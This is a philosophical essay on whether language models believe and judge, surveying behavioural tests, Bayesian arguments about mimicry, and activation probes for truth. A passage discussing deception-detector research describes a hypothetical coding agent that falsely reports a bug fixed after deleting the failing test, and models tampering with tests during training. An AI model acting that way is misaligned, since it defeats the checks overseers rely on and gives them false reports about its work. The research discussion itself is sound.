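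Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue from the opposite direction. As Millière and Buckner explain, they start from our everyday practice of saying that a language model has answered a question. Answering requires beliefs and intentions, so if we are justified in saying that the model answered, we are justified in attributing those to it too. Davidson could agree that answering requires beliefs and intentions, but conclude that if we have no grounds for thinking that the model means anything, we were speaking loosely when we said that it answered.

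### Feelings and inferences as part of belief

Dennett and Davidson both start with an interpreter. Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, returns to Ryle's dispositions but adds others that an interpreter can't observe. If Ruth believes that it will rain, she is disposed to take an umbrella. She is also disposed to feel surprised, not just look surprised, if the afternoon is dry, and to conclude, for example, that there will be no picnic. On this view, to believe something is to have enough of the right dispositions to act, feel and think. Someone with only some of them may be between believing it and not believing it.

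Owens (2014), in *A Defence of Dispositionalism*, points out that a dispositional theory is behaviourist only if the only dispositions it counts are dispositions to behave. He thinks philosophers gave up dispositionalism too quickly because they assumed it had failed along with behaviourism. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, reject Schwitzgebel's version of dispositionalism and question its claimed advantage in handling in-between cases.

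If Schwitzgebel is right, behaviour is more closely related to belief than spots are to measles, because being ready to behave in certain ways is part of believing, though only part. The lookup machine has the outward dispositions, but it draws no conclusions and presumably feels nothing, so it falls well short of believing. Someone who has sworn never to reveal a belief may lack most of the outward dispositions but still have the inner ones. Geach's problem about wants still applies to the outward dispositions.

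An observer who sees the outward part of the pattern can infer the rest only if the parts usually go together. They do in people, but we would have to find out whether they do in a machine, and we can't learn that from the behaviour itself.

### Weighing the rival explanation

The other reply to the missing premise is that we can infer that a system judges when this explains its behaviour better than the alternatives do. Detectives infer a culprit and doctors infer a disease in the same way, without defining either as the evidence for it.

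Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, shows how much depends on the alternatives. Let *J* be the hypothesis that a system makes judgments, and let *B* be some impressive piece of behaviour. Then the probability of *J* once we have observed *B* is

P(*J* | *B*) = P(*J*) × P(*B* | *J*) / [P(*J*) × P(*B* | *J*) + P(not *J*) × P(*B* | not *J*)]

Here P(*J*) is the probability we gave to judgment beforehand, known as the "prior", and P(*B* | *J*) is the chance of the behaviour if the system does judge. To take invented numbers, suppose that out of 1,000 systems 100 make judgments and the other 900 are mimics, which make none. The prior is therefore 0.1. Suppose also that a judging system has a 0.9 chance of behaving in the way we observed. The result then depends on how likely a mimic is to do the same:

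| Chance that a mimic behaves this way | Judging systems that do so | Mimics that do so | Probability that a system that does so judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90 | 810 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 90 | 720 | 0.11 |
| 0.01 | 90 | 9 | 0.91 |

The judging systems are equally likely to produce the behaviour in every row. Observing the behaviour barely changes the probability of judgment when a mimic has a 0.8 chance of producing it, but makes judgment ten times as likely as not when the mimic's chance is 0.01. If the mimic's chance equals the judging system's, the observation doesn't change the probability at all. In the second step of the argument, the critic claims that the two chances are always equal, whatever the system does and however much of it we observe.

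Collecting more behaviour of the same kind may not help much. If a mimic had a 0.8 chance of passing each of ten independent tests, a system that passed all ten would have only about a 0.27 probability of making judgments. Tests are seldom independent, since a trick that gets a mimic through one conversation usually gets it through the next. Akoğlan describes a program called PC Therapist, which convinced five of the ten judges at the first Loebner Prize contest in 1991 that it was human. Its maker had given it a whimsical manner, so the judges put up with replies that made little sense. They would have learned little from another hour of whimsical conversation, but one question that needed a straight answer might have exposed the program.

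The calculation also needs a prior, which the behaviour in question can't supply. Two people can agree about everything a system does, and about how likely a mimic would be to do the same, yet disagree about whether the system judges because they started with different priors. Strong enough evidence would bring their views close together, but weak evidence would barely change them.

### Other people

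In 1865 John Stuart Mill gave a well-known account of how we know that other people have minds. He found that in himself, feelings came between what happened to his body and what his body did. He saw the same kinds of causes and effects in other people and inferred that they had feelings in between too. The usual objection is that this generalises from a single example. Wittgenstein asked how one could do that "so irresponsibly".

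Treating other minds as an explanation makes the argument stronger. Ruth and her brother belong to the same species, have the same kind of brain, and learned to talk from the same parents. She knows that her own brain and upbringing led her to make judgments. It would be extraordinary if his had produced the same behaviour in an entirely different way. Nobody built him to imitate her, and his brain is too small to store Block's table.

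These facts give Ruth a very high prior that her brother makes judgments. If she starts at 0.99, and he then says something that even a mimic would have a 0.8 chance of saying, the probability rises only to about 0.991. His remark barely changes her belief, because she was already nearly certain for other reasons. Because we talk to other people all day and are used to being sure that they think, we can easily suppose that the talking convinced us.

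According to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, we ordinarily believe that someone else has a mind because that person is indistinguishable from us "in all the relevant respects". He says Turing took the relevant respect to be what someone can do as a pen-pal, but Harnad thinks that manipulating symbols is not enough. In Ruth's case, however, much of the relevant likeness between her and her brother is in what he is made of and how he grew up, rather than in what he can do.

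Behaviour matters far more when the question is *what* Ruth's brother has judged. Ruth can't learn from his brain and upbringing whether he has noticed the clouds. She needs to see him reach for his coat, and to know that he isn't simply cold. The other possible explanations for his reaching are other judgments and other wants, and she knows roughly how common those are.

Even people can explain their actions fluently and get the cause wrong. Owens describes a patient whose surgeons had cut the connection between the two halves of his brain. Experimenters showed a snowy scene to the right half and a chicken's claw to the left half, which controls speech. His left hand, which the right half controls, then picked out a picture of a shovel. When asked why, he said that shovels are used to clean out chicken coops. The answer was sensible, but it can't have been why he chose the shovel, because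 the half that made the choice had not seen the claw. The patient surely makes judgments, but his explanation would have sounded just as good whether or not the judgment it mentions had guided his hand, so it was poor evidence that the judgment had done so.

### Systems trained on human text

We share neither biology nor upbringing with a language model, and we know of a process that would produce human-sounding remarks regardless of whether it has feelings or makes judgments. In 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, claimed that the company's language model LaMDA had feelings. The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch discussed the case in an essay for *Aeon* (extracts in LSE 2023 and YFile 2023). We normally take a convincing description of a feeling as a sign that the speaker has felt it. But LaMDA's training text contains a lot of information about which descriptions people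 find convincing, and its makers designed it to produce what a person might say. We should therefore expect convincing descriptions from it whether or not it feels anything. Andrews and Birch call this a form of gaming, though they stress that the system need not intend to deceive anyone, or intend anything.

If a model kept returning to its own feelings, even when asked for advertising copy, that would look less like imitation. It still would not prove that the model has feelings because, as the extract published by LSE points out, persuading users that a system is sentient could serve many other objectives. In Built In's *Testing for Sentience in AI*, Birch says the difficulty is telling whether the signs are there because the system is sentient or because it has learned how to persuade us.

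Andrews and Birch write about feeling, but much of what they say also applies to judgment. People often say things like "On reflection, I think it will rain after all", so a program that continues text in likely ways will produce such sentences at suitable moments. In the table's terms, the mimic's chance of producing the sentence is close to the judging system's, so the sentence is almost no evidence about whether the system judges. The same is true of a model's statement that it has no opinions, if its developers trained it to say so.

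The objection is weaker for judgment than for feeling. A system can describe a toothache perfectly without having one, but a correct answer to a new problem requires something to have worked it out. A system that tried to persuade us of its feelings in order to get something else would also be a poor example of one that makes no judgments, because it would have to keep track of what we believe and what would change our minds.

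The natural reply to the mimicry objection is therefore to set tasks that a mimic would probably fail. Suppose a tester invents a village where people put a blue plate in the window when they expect rain. She asks which farmers will leave their cut hay in the field, then adds that one farmer with a plate in his window has insured his hay and wants it to spoil. Someone who understands the story will expect him to leave the hay out, like the farmers with no plate. A program that had learned only the usual sentences about rain and hay would probably say that he will bring it in.

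Millière and Buckner recommend this approach. They call a system's performance at best "defeasible evidence" of an underlying ability, because the system may have met the test in its training text or may be relying on a superficial cue. New test materials and careful comparisons help to rule out both. Researchers can also control what a model learns from. In one experiment they report, the models had seen only sentences in which the subject stood next to its verb, but they could still match the verb to its subject when many words separated them. That result is about grammar, not judgment, but it shows how an experimenter can make copying an unlikely explanation.

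Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, are more cautious about what such tests can show. They support rewriting standard tests so that a model can't have memorised them, but call this only the beginning. A person who can no longer speak may still compose music or solve a logic puzzle, so we can test their thinking without language, whereas every test of thinking in a text-only model is also a test of language. Van Dijk and colleagues also warn against reading too much into failure, since children's results on similar tests change with the wording of the question.

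New tasks are good evidence against the suspicion that a system is reciting or relying on superficial cues. They are much weaker evidence against the view that it has learned general methods for working out what a sensible person would say, and still judges nothing. Such a system would do as well as Ruth on the question about the hay. The mimic's chance is then back at 0.9, and harder questions won't lower it, because a sceptic who holds this view expects the same answers as everyone else. But the sceptic should explain what the system lacks. If it lacks experience, or any history with real rain, then it really does differ from Ruth, though we can't tell this from its answers. If the sceptic can't name anything it lacks, an interpretationist can fairly ask what it means to say that the system judges nothing.

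## What have behavioural tests of language models shown about their beliefs?

The interpretationists' strategy is to treat a system as a rational believer. Researchers can test how well this works for a language model, and the results have changed as the models have improved.

In an early study, *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) tested models with about 100 million parameters, far fewer than the 70 billion of Llama 2. If a model believes that a viper is a vertebrate, it should give the same answer when someone rewords the question, and it should also accept that a viper has a brain. The models scored under 70 per cent for consistency across rewordings and had mixed results on accepting what their answers implied. Hase and colleagues concluded that the models had belief-like qualities only to a limited extent.

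### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026) set a harder test in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They inferred a single number from some of a model's answers about a case, meant to measure how strongly the model believed something. They then used that number to predict the model's other answers about the same case.

They collected 500 cases of each of three kinds. In the first, the model read a patient's profile, with details such as age, weight and smoking, and the question was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. The second came from Werewolf, a party game in which players try to work out which of them are secretly werewolves. The model read the transcript of a game up to some point, with the information available to one innocent player, and the question was whether another player was a werewolf. In the third, the model read a description of a social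 science experiment and had to predict which of two groups would have the higher average result.

Each model answered sixteen prompts about every case. Three asked how probable something was: one wanted a number, one a choice from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and one a choice among five ranges. The other thirteen asked for a decision. One of these simply asked, for example, whether the patient should have a screening test. The remaining twelve presented four decision problems in three different ways. Here are the three versions of one problem:

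- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20 per cent.
- Decide whether to screen, given that missing a sick patient costs four times as much as screening a healthy one.
- Decide whether to accept a bet that wins 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point if not.

The bet and the screening decision call for the same choice from anyone who wants the best average result. If *p* is the probability of disease, the bet is worth 4*p* − (1 − *p*) points on average, which is positive when *p* is above 20 per cent. The average loss is 4*p* without screening and 1 − *p* with it, so screening is also better when *p* is above 20 per cent. The other three problems had thresholds of 5, 10 and 33.3 per cent.

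Smolin and Wilder called the inferred number *z*. It lies between 0 and 1, and they assumed that it affects each decision according to this formula:

log[*P* / (1 − *P*)] = α + β × log[*z* / (1 − *z*)]

*P* is the probability that the model chooses to act, for example by recommending screening. Smolin and Wilder estimated α and β separately for each decision prompt and required β to be positive, so that a higher *z* always makes acting more likely. If α is 2.77 and β is 2, for example, the model is equally likely to act or not when *z* is 0.2. It has about a 17 per cent chance of acting when *z* is 0.1 and about 75 per cent when *z* is 0.3. A larger β would make the change more abrupt. For the prompt that asked for a numerical probability, Smolin and Wilder assumed that the model's answers would scatter around *z*.

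Without a restriction of this kind, any behaviour would pass the test, because a single number can encode any set of decisions. For example, the digits after the decimal point in 0.1011001110101 could list thirteen decisions, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Anyone who knew the code could "predict" every decision from that number, however senseless the decisions were. The formula prevents this because it only allows *z* to push all the decisions in the same direction, as a degree of belief should.

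Smolin and Wilder estimated the formula from some of the cases and tested it on others. They inferred *z* from a model's three answers about probability and used it to predict the model's thirteen decisions, then did the reverse. They measured success by "concordance", which is roughly how often the predictions put two cases in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. For the most capable of the nine models, concordance was about 0.8 to 0.95, and the predictions accounted for about 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. The predictions were much less accurate for the less capable models. Using two numbers instead of one, or a more flexible formula, did not detectably improve them.

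The predictions also worked for kinds of prompt that the formula had not been fitted to. Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula to two of the three ways of presenting a decision and tested it on the third. They also fitted it to two subjects, such as kidney disease and Werewolf, and tested it on the other. Even when they changed both the presentation and the subject at once, the predictions remained highly accurate for the most capable models, but got significantly worse for weaker ones.

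### Where the wants come from

Geach objected that behaviour shows a belief only if we take the agent's wants for granted. We couldn't tell whether Anna or Ben expected rain, for example, because we didn't know how much each minded getting wet. Smolin and Wilder deal with this by stating the payoffs in the prompt, such as the penalty for missing a patient or what a bet pays.

But a model may not act on the payoffs in its prompt, just as Ruth could hear that a missed patient counts four times as much and ignore it. So Smolin and Wilder worked out the value of *z* at which each model was equally likely to act or not, and compared it with the threshold in the instructions. Of the three models they show, the strongest, GPT-5.6 Terra, came closer to the instructed thresholds than Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B. The way they presented the decision made little difference to Terra. Models often needed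 a higher probability to act when the decision was a bet.

This is good evidence that the strongest model's answers follow the payoffs in the prompt. It doesn't entirely rule out a case like Ben's, though, because the scale for *z* comes from the probabilities the model itself reports. A system could report a probability of 0.2 whenever its real degree of belief is 0.8, and value points differently depending on whether the patient is ill, in exactly the way that cancels out the difference. It would then give the same sixteen answers as a system whose degree of belief really was 0.2. Nobody has any reason to think that GPT-5.6 Terra is like this, but to rule it out we have to assume that the model reports its probabilities straightforwardly, much as Davidson's interpreter has to assume that a speaker is usually sincere.

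### Beliefs, judgments and a risk calculator

If *z* measures a degree of belief, the model presumably had no such belief about a particular patient until it read the profile. It read the profile again for each of the sixteen prompts and wrote out its reasoning before answering. So if the model judges anything, it made sixteen separate judgments about the patient, and they agreed well enough for one number to describe them. It is as if Ruth looked at the same sky sixteen times, forgetting each time that she had seen it before, and kept reaching about the same conclusion. From one prompt to the next, the model keeps its tendency to draw that conclusion from that evidence.

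Smolin and Wilder argue that "belief" is a useful concept for predicting what highly capable models will do, at least in settings like these. They accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that the results are evidence of belief. They also warn that the models may arrive at their answers quite differently from people.

A sceptic could point to the simple risk calculators that doctors use. One might use a formula to work out a patient's probability of kidney disease from their age and blood pressure, then recommend screening if the probability is above a threshold. The probability alone would predict every recommendation, but hardly anyone would say that the calculator believes the patient is ill.

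An interpretationist could reply that the calculator is like a thermostat. Its formula describes everything it does, so talk of its beliefs adds nothing. No formula that short describes a system that can assess patients, werewolves and experiments, and follow instructions about payoffs in ordinary English. This is why the predictions for unfamiliar subjects and prompts matter most. They suggest that *z* connects behaviour that otherwise has little in common, as the unity condition requires of a belief.

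That seems right, but the test covers only yes-or-no questions and single decisions. It also doesn't rule out the sceptic's view that the model has learned to work out what a sensible forecaster would say, since a good imitation of one would be just as consistent.

### When saying is all there is to do

The thirteen decisions were also only words. A model "accepted" a bet by printing "Accept the bet", and nobody paid it or took anything from it.

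Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that this is a general problem with models that only hold conversations. To check a method for detecting deception by AI systems, researchers need examples in which they are confident that a system was trying to deceive someone, so they have to know what it believes.

The most convincing evidence of what a person believes is an action that contradicts what they say, as when Ruth hid an umbrella in her picnic basket. A model that only talks can't provide this evidence. If it says one thing in one place and the opposite in another, no separate action shows which statement it believes.

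Smith and colleagues add that we know much less about what a language model wants than about what an animal wants. We can reasonably guess that an animal is trying to feed, flee, fight or mate, so we can often infer what it believes from what it does. With a language model, we may have to guess both the beliefs and the wants. What the model seems to believe also changes easily with the prompt. If a tester describes a strange situation to see whether the model will lie, the description may change what the model believes about the situation or lead it to play a part, and both are difficult to tell from lying.

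They suggest studying models that act as well as talk. Suppose a programming agent reports that it has fixed a bug, but the log shows that it deleted the test that exposed the bug. The command to delete the test was also a string of tokens, but it removed the test whether or not anyone believed the report. A tester can compare what the agent said with what it did, which is impossible with a model that only answers questions.

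Even this may not show what the agent believed. Smith and colleagues think that when models tamper with tests in training, they have probably just learned a response that earns a reward. They compare this to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may want its owner to believe something false, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. We could learn more by checking whether it keeps whining when its owner clearly doesn't believe it. Similarly, a tester could check whether the agent still deletes tests when someone will obviously look for them.

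*AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses simulated characters whose actions a language model chooses. One character's description includes the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. If the character then invites guests and decorates a room, an interpretationist can explain this by the goal together with beliefs about who lives nearby and what people like at parties. As in Smolin and Wilder's test, someone has written down the goal, which makes the behaviour much easier to interpret. But whether the system really wants a party is as open to dispute as whether it believes anything.

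### Defining a concept and using it

Some researchers have tested whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that an exam can test people's understanding while covering only a tiny part of a subject, because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions will expose the mistake. But if a model can misunderstand a concept in ways that no person does, it might answer all those questions correctly and still not understand the concept. They call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages in the story about Potemkin.

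Seven models were asked to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2 per cent of their definitions were correct. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it was asked to recognise examples of the concept, to produce one, and to edit something so that it became an example or stopped being one. The models failed about 40 per cent of the time at producing and at editing. When recognising examples, they got about 28 answers in 100 wrong. The published failure rate for this task is 55 per cent because it uses a scale on which guessing counts as 100 per cent. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme, then failed to produce a rhyme when it had to follow the scheme. When asked, it acknowledged that the words didn't rhyme.

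If Geach is right that a concept is an ability we exercise in making judgments, these failures matter more than the definitions. Someone who can recite the definition of a rhyme but can't tell which words rhyme doesn't have the concept. We would also expect a mimic to give correct definitions, because the training text is full of them.

However, Mancoridis and colleagues assume that a person who can define a concept can also use it, which is doubtful for some of their tasks. Many people can say what a Shakespearean sonnet is but couldn't write one, and someone can explain the sunk cost fallacy (sticking with something because of what one has already spent on it) without noticing it in a friend's story. People may therefore fail in some of the same ways as the models. The failure to rhyme is harder to explain this way, because it is strange for someone to explain rhyme, recognise that two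 words don't rhyme, and still offer them as a rhyme.

The figures also come from older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so they don't measure how often the best models of late 2026 fail in this way. Smolin and Wilder found that more capable models were more consistent, which gives some reason to expect fewer such failures now, though they tested decisions rather than concepts. Regardless of the figures, an exam designed to catch human misunderstandings may miss other kinds.

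### Moore's paradox as a test

In *Assertion and Belief* (2026), Zheng, Cao and colleagues used Moore's paradox to test whether language models take account of what a speaker does by asserting something. They turned 200 simple statements into sentences like Moore's, such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that". They told twelve models that someone called Robin had sincerely said such a sentence, and asked whether this made sense.

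Overall, the models accepted these sentences less often than ordinary ones and more often than outright contradictions, and people rank the three kinds in the same order. The models might have memorised that sentences of this form are odd, so Zheng and colleagues changed the wording while keeping the meaning. The models were generally no more willing to accept the reworded sentences.

They then kept the wording and changed the situation. Robin is now in a classroom, where each student has to read out a sentence from a worksheet and add a comment. Her worksheet says "The side gate is closed." She reads it out and adds "but I don't believe that." This makes sense, because reading a sentence aloud doesn't commit her to believing it. To check that the classroom didn't simply make models accept anything, they also tried an ordinary sentence and one in which Robin wasn't reading the first part.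 The average changes in how often the models accepted each sentence, in percentage points, were:

| What Robin says in the classroom | Models that reason in writing first | Models that answer at once |
|---|---|---|
| "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that" | +53 | +40 |
| An ordinary sentence, ending "but that's okay" | +6 | +15 |
| "It's my turn, but I don't believe that" | −4 | +10 |

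Most models' answers depended on whether Robin was asserting the sentence or reading it. A natural conclusion is that these models worked out what she must believe in each case.

Zheng and colleagues tested this conclusion with two further sets of questions. In one set, they described Robin's situation and asked how likely she was to say various things. In the other, they told the model what she had said and asked how likely she was to be in each situation. If a model interprets Robin by thinking about what she would say, its two sets of answers should match. In one example, Robin has good evidence that a glass walkway is safe, but she is frightened and believes that it isn't. Most models answered that she would say it wasn't safe, and ruled out her saying "It is safe, but I don't believe it". But when told that she had said this, most of the same models answered that she might well be in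 that situation. Such mismatches became more common when the models reasoned in writing first.

The models' written reasoning suggested another explanation. When Zheng and colleagues gave no context, the models reached "no" by recalling a rule in about 70 per cent of the reasoning examined, naming Moore's paradox or stating that a sincere assertion implies belief. When the situation made the sentence reasonable, the models mostly reinterpreted it, for example as a report of what was on the page. None of the reasoning went from Robin's evidence and beliefs to what she was entitled to assert. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models seem to know the paradox as a fact about certain sentences, without applying the requirements that assertion places on a speaker.

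This is good evidence that a famous philosophical example makes a poor test, because the models have read about it, but weaker evidence that they can't reason about what a speaker believes. As Zheng and colleagues acknowledge, written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. They also tested mostly fairly small models. People might give mismatched answers to the two sets of questions too. A philosophy student would probably also recognise Moore's paradox and apply the rule, and applying a rule to a new sentence is a way of making a judgment about it. The test also covers only what Robin believes, not whether the model believes its own assertions.

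### Who thinks that the models have beliefs?

According to *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), "inflationists" think at least some everyday mental descriptions of language models are correct, while "deflationists" think all such descriptions are mistaken.

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, go further than most inflationists and hold that models like ChatGPT understand, believe, want, know and intend things. One of their arguments starts from the everyday remark that a model has answered a question. If something answers a question, they argue, it knows something; if it knows something, it believes it; and if it acts, it intends something. They reject the objection that a language model is "just" a program for predicting tokens, since a low-level description of how something works doesn't show what else it can do. They also point out that people make mistakes in reasoning and planning,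 so a model's mistakes don't prove that it has no mind.

Cappelen and Dever describe their approach as "evidential, not functionalist", and they set consciousness aside. Because they use behaviour only as evidence, they don't need to deny Geach's claim that judgment is something other than a pattern of behaviour. Their approach is weakest in its reliance on connections between answering, knowing and believing that may not hold outside human beings. If a person answers a question about haiku correctly, we can usually infer that they know what a haiku is, but Mancoridis and colleagues give a reason to doubt that inference for a model. Cappelen and Dever would regard this doubt as unfair to machines. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) reports that they want to remove assumptions about human beings from the philosophy of mind and language. But we learned the connections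 they rely on from human beings too.

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman defend interpretationism, which is easier to test. Their definition, as quoted by Smolin and Wilder, requires the predictions to succeed "sufficiently well" but doesn't specify how well. On this view, some models may have beliefs while others don't. Smolin and Wilder's results would be strong evidence that GPT-5.6 Terra has beliefs, but much weaker evidence that Gemma 3 4B does.

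The main example in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), by Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, is a model that uses a new name to refer to something. A library only passes on what its authors meant, and a model might pass on names from its training text in the same way. But if the model invents a name, nobody in that text used it for that thing. Lederman and Mahowald argue that it is easier to explain this by attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to the model than by describing its inner workings. An interpretationist will treat that as direct evidence that the model has them. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein look for internal representations and dispositions to act. They find the evidence about action inconclusive, which fits Smith and colleagues' worry about models that only talk.

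In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have a literal meaning only if someone produces them with certain intentions. They think language models can't plausibly have those intentions, so they conclude that the models' words mean nothing. Cappelen and Dever largely agree with them about what answering a question requires, but are confident that language models do answer questions, and so infer that the models have intentions. More behavioural tests are unlikely to settle this disagreement, because each side can interpret the same outputs to fit its own view.

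Giannakidou and Mari (2024) argue in *The Human and the Mechanical* that to assert something, a person has to judge whether it is true, using both evidence about the world and their own preferences and private beliefs. They think ChatGPT has neither and so can only mimic this judgment. Their claim about evidence seems too strong. A model that reads a patient's profile receives information about a real person, though only in words, and its answer depends on that information. Their claim that ChatGPT lacks preferences and beliefs comes close to assuming their conclusion, because whether a model has beliefs of its own is the question in dispute.

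Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher at Imperial College London, argued in 2022 that a bare language model only computes which words are likely to come next. He said we shouldn't describe it as believing anything about the world, because it can't check its words against the world and correct them. He allowed that a larger system built around a model, with cameras or a robot body, might be different. In 2023 he and two colleagues suggested describing a chatbot as playing a character, which lets us use words like "believes" about the character without applying them literally to the model. He later complained that readers had wrongly taken him to think that a language model is nothing more than a predictor of words. He said he was concerned with how we use words, in the spirit of Wittgenstein's later work, and was not making a claim about what the models really are.

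Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne think there are serious reasons both for and against saying that chatbots assert things, and they look for a position in between. They reject the views that chatbots only make assertions on behalf of someone else, such as the company, and that we merely pretend they assert things. They compare chatbots with young children, who come to make full assertions gradually, and propose that chatbots make "proto-assertions", which have some but not all of the features of assertion. This fits the evidence better than a simple yes or no. But if an assertion is the outward sign of a judgment, we still need to know whether a proto-assertion is a sign of a judgment, of something like one, or of nothing.

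### The network, the conversation or the persona

If a language model does have beliefs, it isn't obvious what holds them. Smolin and Wilder list several candidates from recent work by David Chalmers, by Pierre Beckmann and Patrick Butlin, and by Goldstein and Lederman. The candidates include the network itself, the network together with the text of one conversation, and a persona, which is the network while it presents a particular character, such as a helpful assistant or the villain of a story.

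It is natural to attribute to the network the beliefs that a model learned in training and repeats in almost every conversation, such as that Paris is the capital of France. But the same network takes part in many conversations at once. If one user has told it that a storm is coming and another has told it that the sky is clear, the network would have to believe both. The numbers set in training also normally stay the same during conversations. So if a judgment that a patient is ill occurs at a particular time, it has to occur when the network processes a particular text. Any belief it starts will last only as long as that text is available.

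Smolin and Wilder tested how much the probabilities a model gives depend on the text of the conversation. They had two models reason in writing about each case several times, then took five pieces of reasoning per case and asked for a probability five times after each one. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. Probabilities that followed the same piece of reasoning generally helped predict a model's decisions. Those that followed a different piece usually helped too, so conversations with the same network have a good deal in common.

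This shows that attributing different beliefs to different conversations is sometimes useful, but not that each conversation is a separate believer. Ruth might also reach different conclusions about the same clouds on two occasions, and she would still be one person. However, Ruth can remember her earlier conclusion and wonder why she changed her mind. A model in one conversation usually has no access to the other, so it can't use either one to correct the other.

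Other differences arise because the model is playing a persona. If a user asks a model to answer as a sailor who trusts old sayings about the weather, it may predict rain because the sky was red that morning, although it would normally rely on a forecast. It seems wrong to say the network has changed its mind, and more natural to say the sailor expects rain. But the sailor may expect rain only in the sense in which Sherlock Holmes believes the butler is lying, which doesn't require anyone to believe it. The helpful assistant is a harder case, because developers train the model to present that character and it appears in most conversations. An observer who has only the model's words may be unable to tell whether the assistant is another role or the thing that has the beliefs.

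The choice affects what the tests show. A model that says different things in two conversations is inconsistent only if the same believer was speaking in both. Otherwise, two believers disagree, as when Ruth expects rain and her brother expects sunshine. Likewise, if each of Smolin and Wilder's sixteen prompts began a new conversation with its own believer, their results show that sixteen believers with the same network and the same evidence tend to agree.

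## What does evidence from inside a language model add?

Smolin and Wilder inferred their single number from the models' output. Researchers who have a copy of a network can also record every number it calculates while processing a sentence. Looking inside can settle the question of judgment for some systems. Anyone who opened Block's lookup machine would find a list of conversations, and would have no reason left to think it had concluded that it was going to rain. A language model is much harder to interpret, because the recording is an enormous list of unlabelled numbers, and researchers have to work out whether any of them amount to taking something to be true.

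### How a probe works

When a network processes a sentence, it represents each token as a list of numbers, called activations, and changes the list at each of a series of stages, called layers. A token's list can pick up information from earlier tokens, so the last token's list can reflect the whole sentence. Goldstein and Levinstein look for representations of the world in the activations. Activations exist only while the network is processing the text, and judgments happen at particular times, so if a model makes judgments, the activations are the natural place to look for those too.

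A probe is a small separate program that tries to read something off the activations. To look for a sign of truth, researchers usually proceed like this:

1. They give the network many sentences that they know to be true or false, and record the activations for the last token of each sentence at one layer.
2. They fit a classifier to some of the recordings, so that it learns to tell the true sentences from the false ones. It never sees the sentences themselves.
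3. They test the classifier on new sentences, preferably about another subject.
4. They alter the activations in the direction that the classifier associates with falsehood, and see whether the network's output changes to match.

In the model that Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, mainly studied, each token has 4,096 activations at every layer. Two are enough for an invented example:

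| Sentence | First activation | Second activation | Probe's probability that it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tripoli is in Libya | 3 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Lima is in Peru | 2 | 4 | 0.88 |
| Tripoli is in Peru | −2 | 3 | 0.12 |
| Lima is in Libya | −3 | 1 | 0.05 |

The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results to get a score *s*, and turns the score into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)). Fitting the probe means finding weights that give true sentences high probabilities and false ones low probabilities. Here a weight of 1 for the first activation and 0 for the second is enough. Researchers would say that truth has a "direction" in this layer, along the first activation. To carry out the last step, they could ask the model whether Tripoli is in Libya, change the 3 to −3 while the model processes the question, and see whether its answer changes from yes to no.

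An example from Goldstein and Levinstein shows why the last step matters. Researchers trained a small model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes could read from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. But the activations might have held only a record of the moves, from which the probe computed the position. So the researchers edited the activations to change the colour of a square. The model then predicted moves that suited the altered board, which is good evidence that it was using the position to predict moves.

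### The trouble with "not"

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported that probes could separate true sentences from false ones on subjects such as animals, cities and inventions, even when fitted to other subjects. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment on a model with 33 billion parameters and got similar results. On general scientific facts, for example, their probes were right 81 to 83 per cent of the time. When they added "not" to the sentences, the same kind of probe was right only 37 to 41 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. When they also fitted the probes to the original facts and to some negated sentences about companies, the score rose only to between 53 and 60 per cent.

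A score below half suggests that the probes had detected something like whether the things mentioned in a sentence are associated with each other. The earth and the sun are associated in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" just as they are in the true version, so such a probe would do well as long as the sentences didn't contain "not".

Levinstein and Herrmann also tested a method that needs no labels. It trains a probe to give a sentence and its negation probabilities that add up to 1, without giving both 0.5. A probe can meet this seemingly reasonable requirement perfectly without measuring belief, by giving 1 to every sentence without "not" and 0 to every sentence with it. Their probes had mostly learned to do this, and were right 50 to 57 per cent of the time.

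Later work has superseded these results. *Truth is Universal* (2024), by Lennart Bürger and two colleagues, reports that a classifier designed to handle negation separates simple true and false statements with 94 per cent accuracy. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attributed the earlier failures to weaker models rather than to the probes. They fitted probes to affirmative sentences on six subjects and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six subjects with the smallest model from the older Llama 2 family and succeeded on all six with the largest chat model tested, though any result better than chance counted as success.

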